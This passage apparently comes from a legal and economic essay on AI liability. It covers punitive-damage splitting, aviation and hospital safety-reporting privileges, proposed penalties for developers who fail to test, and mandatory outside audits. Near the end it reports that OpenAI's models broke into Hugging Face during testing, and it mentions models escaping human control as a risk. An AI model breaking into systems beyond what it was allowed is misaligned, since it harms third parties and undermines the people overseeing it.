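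The *Oregon Revised Statutes* give the plaintiff 30 percent of punitive damages, a fund for crime victims 60 percent and a courthouse account 10 percent. The plaintiff's lawyer takes a fee from the 30 percent and may take as much as 20 percent of the whole award, so the plaintiff could end up with 10 percent of it. Any money the defendant pays goes first to actual losses and legal costs, so the state's share doesn't reduce the victim's compensation. A judge may reduce punitive damages if the company has since taken reasonable steps to prevent a repeat, which gives a developer a reason to fix its model even after the developer has been caught.

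Eight states had laws of this kind in 2011, according to The Sedona Conference's *Split Recovery Statutes* (2011), a paper from a legal research group. Missouri's law sent half of each award to a fund for other tort victims, so the money still went to compensation.

Taking part of the award gives the plaintiff less reason to investigate. In the earlier example, a $150,000 investigation was worth $400,000 on average to the family in punitive damages. In Oregon the family and its lawyer would share 30 percent of that, or $120,000, so they wouldn't pay for the investigation. *Split-Award Tort Reform, Firm's Level of Care, and Litigation Outcomes* (Landeo and Nikitin 2006) finds, in a theoretical model, that reducing the plaintiff's share leads a company to take less care, which causes more accidents.

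The two sides can also settle to avoid giving the state a share. In *Found Money?*, Daughety and Reinganum predict that they will settle more often, and for less, when the state would take part of an award. In Oregon, a jury awarded $900,000 in punitive damages against the retailer Target. The parties settled before the judge entered judgment, and their motion to dismiss the case provided nothing for the state, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy's *Oregon Supreme Court decides certified question from Ninth Circuit* (2010). The Oregon Supreme Court held that they had not needed the state's consent, according to a case note in the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Distribution of punitive damages*.

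A state may not want its share of punitive damages, either. After a jury awarded $350 million in punitive damages against the truck maker Freightliner, Oregon settled its claim to $200 million of the award. Horvitz & Levy's *Oregon Drops Punitive Damages Claim in Order to Save Jobs* (2009) gives the reason in its title. A state where a frontier developer employs thousands of people might be just as reluctant to collect from it.

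A fine is the extreme form of decoupling because the state receives all the money. An agency can fine a developer before anyone is hurt, and it doesn't need a victim who can trace the harm to the developer. That makes fines useful against carelessness that would rarely lead to a successful lawsuit. But fines don't compensate victims, and fining a developer that is close to insolvency uses up money its victims could have collected.

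### Air crashes, near misses and repairs

Lawmakers can also leave damages unchanged and limit how plaintiffs use a company's safety records, as the United States has long done in aviation. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates with technical help from the airline and the manufacturers. Federal law forbids using any part of the Board's report in a damages suit over the accident. The Board also keeps lawyers and insurers off its investigating teams, so engineers can speak to one another more freely than they do after a data breach.

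This rule still leaves victims with useful evidence, because the Board reads it as protecting only its conclusions about what caused the crash. Plaintiffs can use the investigators' factual reports, and the investigators can testify about what they found. Plaintiffs hire their own experts to interpret the facts, and they already know which airline to sue. A similar rule for AI would let victims see which prompts a tester used and how the model answered, while keeping the tester's opinion of the developer out of court.

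Nobody knows how much candour the rule has produced. Congress adopted it in the 1930s and it covers every crash, so researchers have no comparison group.

A different scheme covers near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about errors and close calls, and it removes names before sharing them. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later learns of a violation from another source, it normally won't fine or suspend someone who filed a report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the protection doesn't apply to accidents or crimes. Because it affects only the FAA's penalties, an injured person can still sue, so victims lose less under it than under the other protections.

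Trout and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to run a voluntary, anonymised database for AI incidents, modelled on NASA's database for aviation. Anonymity would be harder to achieve than in aviation, where thousands of flights take off every day. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the details of an unusual incident might identify the developer.

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that a company was careless or that its product was defective. The rule exists partly so that fixing a danger doesn't hurt a company's case. A plaintiff may still use the repair to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company denies it. Federal courts have mostly declined to extend the rule to the investigation that led to the repair, so a developer's retraining of a model may get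 more protection than the memo explaining why the model needed it.

California's version of the rule against using later repairs to prove fault doesn't cover strict product liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court reasoned that a company selling thousands of units would not risk more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep evidence of a repair from one jury. The San Francisco families suing OpenAI could therefore probably use later changes to ChatGPT as evidence for their product claims. The court's reasoning is persuasive for a chatbot that keeps injuring its own users, but less so for a model that strangers misuse, because leaving that danger in place may bring few lawsuits.

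### Hospitals, disclosure and apologies

The law protects internal records more strongly in medicine than in aviation. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send reports of errors to outside groups called patient safety organizations, which look for patterns across hospitals. With narrow exceptions, plaintiffs can't obtain those reports or use them in court. They can still get the patient's medical records, and hospitals can't protect an existing document by sending a copy to one of these organizations.

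Hospitals and patients have fought over which reports the Act protects. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that it doesn't protect reports that state law requires a hospital to make. The federal health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization and that nearly all of those found it valuable. This is evidence that hospitals will volunteer for protected reporting, but it rests on their own opinions and doesn't measure how many injuries the reporting prevented.

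In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when care had been unreasonable. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years, and the hospitals' legal costs fell by about 60 percent.

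Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during the later years, so the programme may not explain the whole decline. The hospitals' spending on compensation fell by about 60 percent too. That is good news only if patients suffered fewer injuries or brought fewer weak claims, and some may instead have accepted less than a court would have awarded. The study tracked only claims and costs, so it can't show which explanation is right.

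State apology laws protect doctors by stopping patients from using an apology as evidence, on the theory that patients who hear one are less likely to sue. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi tested this in a 2019 article, when 39 states and the District of Columbia had such laws. They used a national insurer's records of claims against 90 percent of the doctors in one specialty over eight years. Among doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws made lawsuits more likely and raised the average payment. They made no substantial difference for surgeons.

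A likely explanation is that patients learn from an apology that something went wrong. They can often see a surgical mistake for themselves, but they may never suspect a missed diagnosis. If so, barring courts from using a developer's public report on its model's failures wouldn't protect the developer from what people learn by reading it. Such a bar would help developers most with records the public never sees, which is also where it would hurt victims most.

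In the hypothetical example of the $2 million test, the test records would raise victims' chances of winning from 30 to 90 percent. If a law bars those records from court, the developer tests, because testing costs it $5.5 million in total and not testing costs $6 million. Expected harm drops from $20 million to $5 million, but victims still win only 30 percent of the time, so on average $3.5 million of that harm goes uncompensated.

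That leaves victims better off than no test at all, but worse off if the developer would have tested anyway. If victims could win half their cases without the records, the developer would test even if victims could use the records in court. Barring the records would then raise the unpaid harm from $0.5 million to $2.5 million without preventing any additional harm. A legislature that wants such a rule should therefore limit it to harms that victims can rarely trace.

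### Four penalties for not looking

Ramakrishnan would instead penalize developers for ignorance. He sets out four laws that a legislature might consider. Each would apply only after someone has successfully sued the developer or the developer has wrongfully caused a catastrophe.

1. **Extra damages for failing to investigate or disclose.** The developer pays more than the victim's loss if it did not discover the incident and report it to the public or the government. In a milder version, it pays extra only if it did not take reasonable steps to do so.
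2. **Extra damages for lacking independent investigators.** The developer pays more if it did not employ competent outsiders to check periodically for that kind of harm.
3. **Personal liability for officers and directors.** If the harm is catastrophic and the company had no such outsiders, its leaders have to compensate the victims themselves.
4. **Penalties for omitting a rival's precaution.** If a catastrophe might not have happened had the developer used a safeguard that a comparable developer was already using, the company pays penalties or extra damages, and its leaders are personally liable.

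The money from the first two could go to the plaintiff or the government, so a legislature could combine them with decoupling.

In the $2 million example, suppose victims can use the test records, and a court adds an award of A million dollars each time someone wins a suit against an untested model. There is a 1 in 5 chance of a flaw and a 30 percent chance that victims win, so the developer tests once

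0.2 × 0.3 × (100 + A) > 8.5

or when A is about $42 million. The table compares the remedies in millions of dollars.

| Remedy | Developer's cost, untested | Developer's cost, tested | Choice | Expected harm | Harm left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8.5 | No test | 20 | 14 |
| Records barred from court | 6 | 5.5 | Test | 5 | 3.5 |
| Extra award of $42 million | 8.52 | 8.5 | Test | 5 | 0.5 |

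The extra award is better than barring the records from evidence because victims can still use them. The developer tests, so it never has to pay the award. The award is also less than half the actual loss, far below the ratios of punitive to compensatory damages that trouble the Supreme Court.

The penalty gets much harder to set when victims can rarely win. If they had only a 1 in 100 chance against an untested model, the extra award would have to be about $4.2 billion. Penalties for silence have the same weakness. If the developer that hid a $100 million incident had a 1 in 10 chance of being found out, extra damages would have to exceed $540 million to make reporting cheaper. The strict version of the first law would also make a developer pay even if it had searched hard and found nothing, while the milder version would have the parties arguing about reasonable care again.

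Many outside testers have close ties to the developers, so a court applying the second law would have to decide whether a particular group was credibly independent. If courts too often found that testers were not, hiring them would give developers little protection.

Personal liability addresses insolvency, because leaders could lose their houses as well as their shares. In Ramakrishnan's earlier example, the developer with $5 billion needed more than $8 billion at stake before it would choose the advanced safety programme. Leaders with another $3 billion in personal assets could roughly close the gap. But much of a founder's fortune may be in the same company's shares, and companies usually buy liability insurance for their directors. A legislature would have to forbid that insurance or require insurers to examine the company's testing before selling a policy.

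Penalizing developers for omitting a precaution that a rival uses could spread good safeguards quickly. It could also spread expensive safeguards of doubtful value, since one comparable company's use of a safeguard is enough to expose the others to the penalty. A rich developer might adopt a costly safeguard partly to burden poorer competitors. Alternatively, the few frontier developers might all hold back, knowing that the first to adopt a safeguard raises the standard for the others. These are guesses about how developers would behave, since no legislature has tried the rule for AI.

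### Required testing and outside audits

Ramakrishnan thinks his four laws deserve consideration but doubts they would be enough. Each depends on someone tracing a harm and winning a case, and no penalty can exceed what the company and its leaders own. The worst dangers, such as models that escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon, are also the ones researchers understand least. He argues that learning more about them may be the most urgent task in governing frontier AI, and that liability hinders it.

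His 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*, suggested that detailed government rules might be premature. In 2025 he and Dean Ball described a range of regulatory options, from a duty to publish information about risky activities to supervision as close as that of nuclear power. But by 2026 he wanted ex ante regulation, meaning duties that apply before any harm occurs. Developers would have to investigate and reduce their models' risks, and private firms or government officials would have the legal power to check that they did so properly.

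Without outside checks, a developer can easily meet a duty to test with a poor test. In the example, a proper test costs the developer $8.5 million in all, $2.5 million more than not testing. Suppose the developer can meet the duty with a $200,000 test that finds the flaw only 1 time in 10, and that victims' chances stay at 30 percent when the test misses it. The weak test costs the developer $6.25 million on average, so the developer chooses it over the proper one. Expected harm falls only from $20 million to $18.5 million. An auditor who can reject the weak test, or run a better one, is worth far more than the duty alone.

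Requiring tests doesn't compensate victims by itself, but it removes most of the reason for keeping test results from them, because developers can no longer avoid creating records by not testing. Staff might still tell outside testers less if they expected a jury to hear it. The aviation compromise, which lets plaintiffs use the facts but not the investigators' conclusions, would limit how much staff hold back.

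Weil argued against this approach in 2024, in reply to Ramakrishnan's earlier article with van der Merwe and Anderljung. He thinks regulators understand frontier AI less well than developers do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. He also thinks developers facing full liability would probably take the clearly worthwhile precautions anyway. And he argues that rules, like negligence law, make companies use established safety practices but not look for new ones.

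Full liability does give a developer a reason to look, but only when victims can trace the harm, as the $2 million example showed. Weil does not address that problem in the 2024 article. His doubts about regulators apply more strongly to rules that dictate how to build a model than to a rule that lets outsiders test it, because an agency needs to know much less to send in a competent tester than to decide what a safe model looks like.

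Weil does accept regulation where liability can't apply. In his example, a company publishes a model's weights, and Chinese developers learn enough from them to catch up. This pushes OpenAI to hurry, and its next model injures people. No court would hold the company that published the weights liable, so he thinks some direct regulation of published weights may be justified. He would also accept security rules and government help against hacking by foreign states.

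Outside testers would need their own liability rule because tests can hurt people too, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. Ramakrishnan suggests that the law might exempt non-profit testers from all liability. An exemption would keep small groups willing to do the work, and people injured by a test could still sue the developer. But if the developer had no say in how the outsiders ran the test, those people might have no one to sue.
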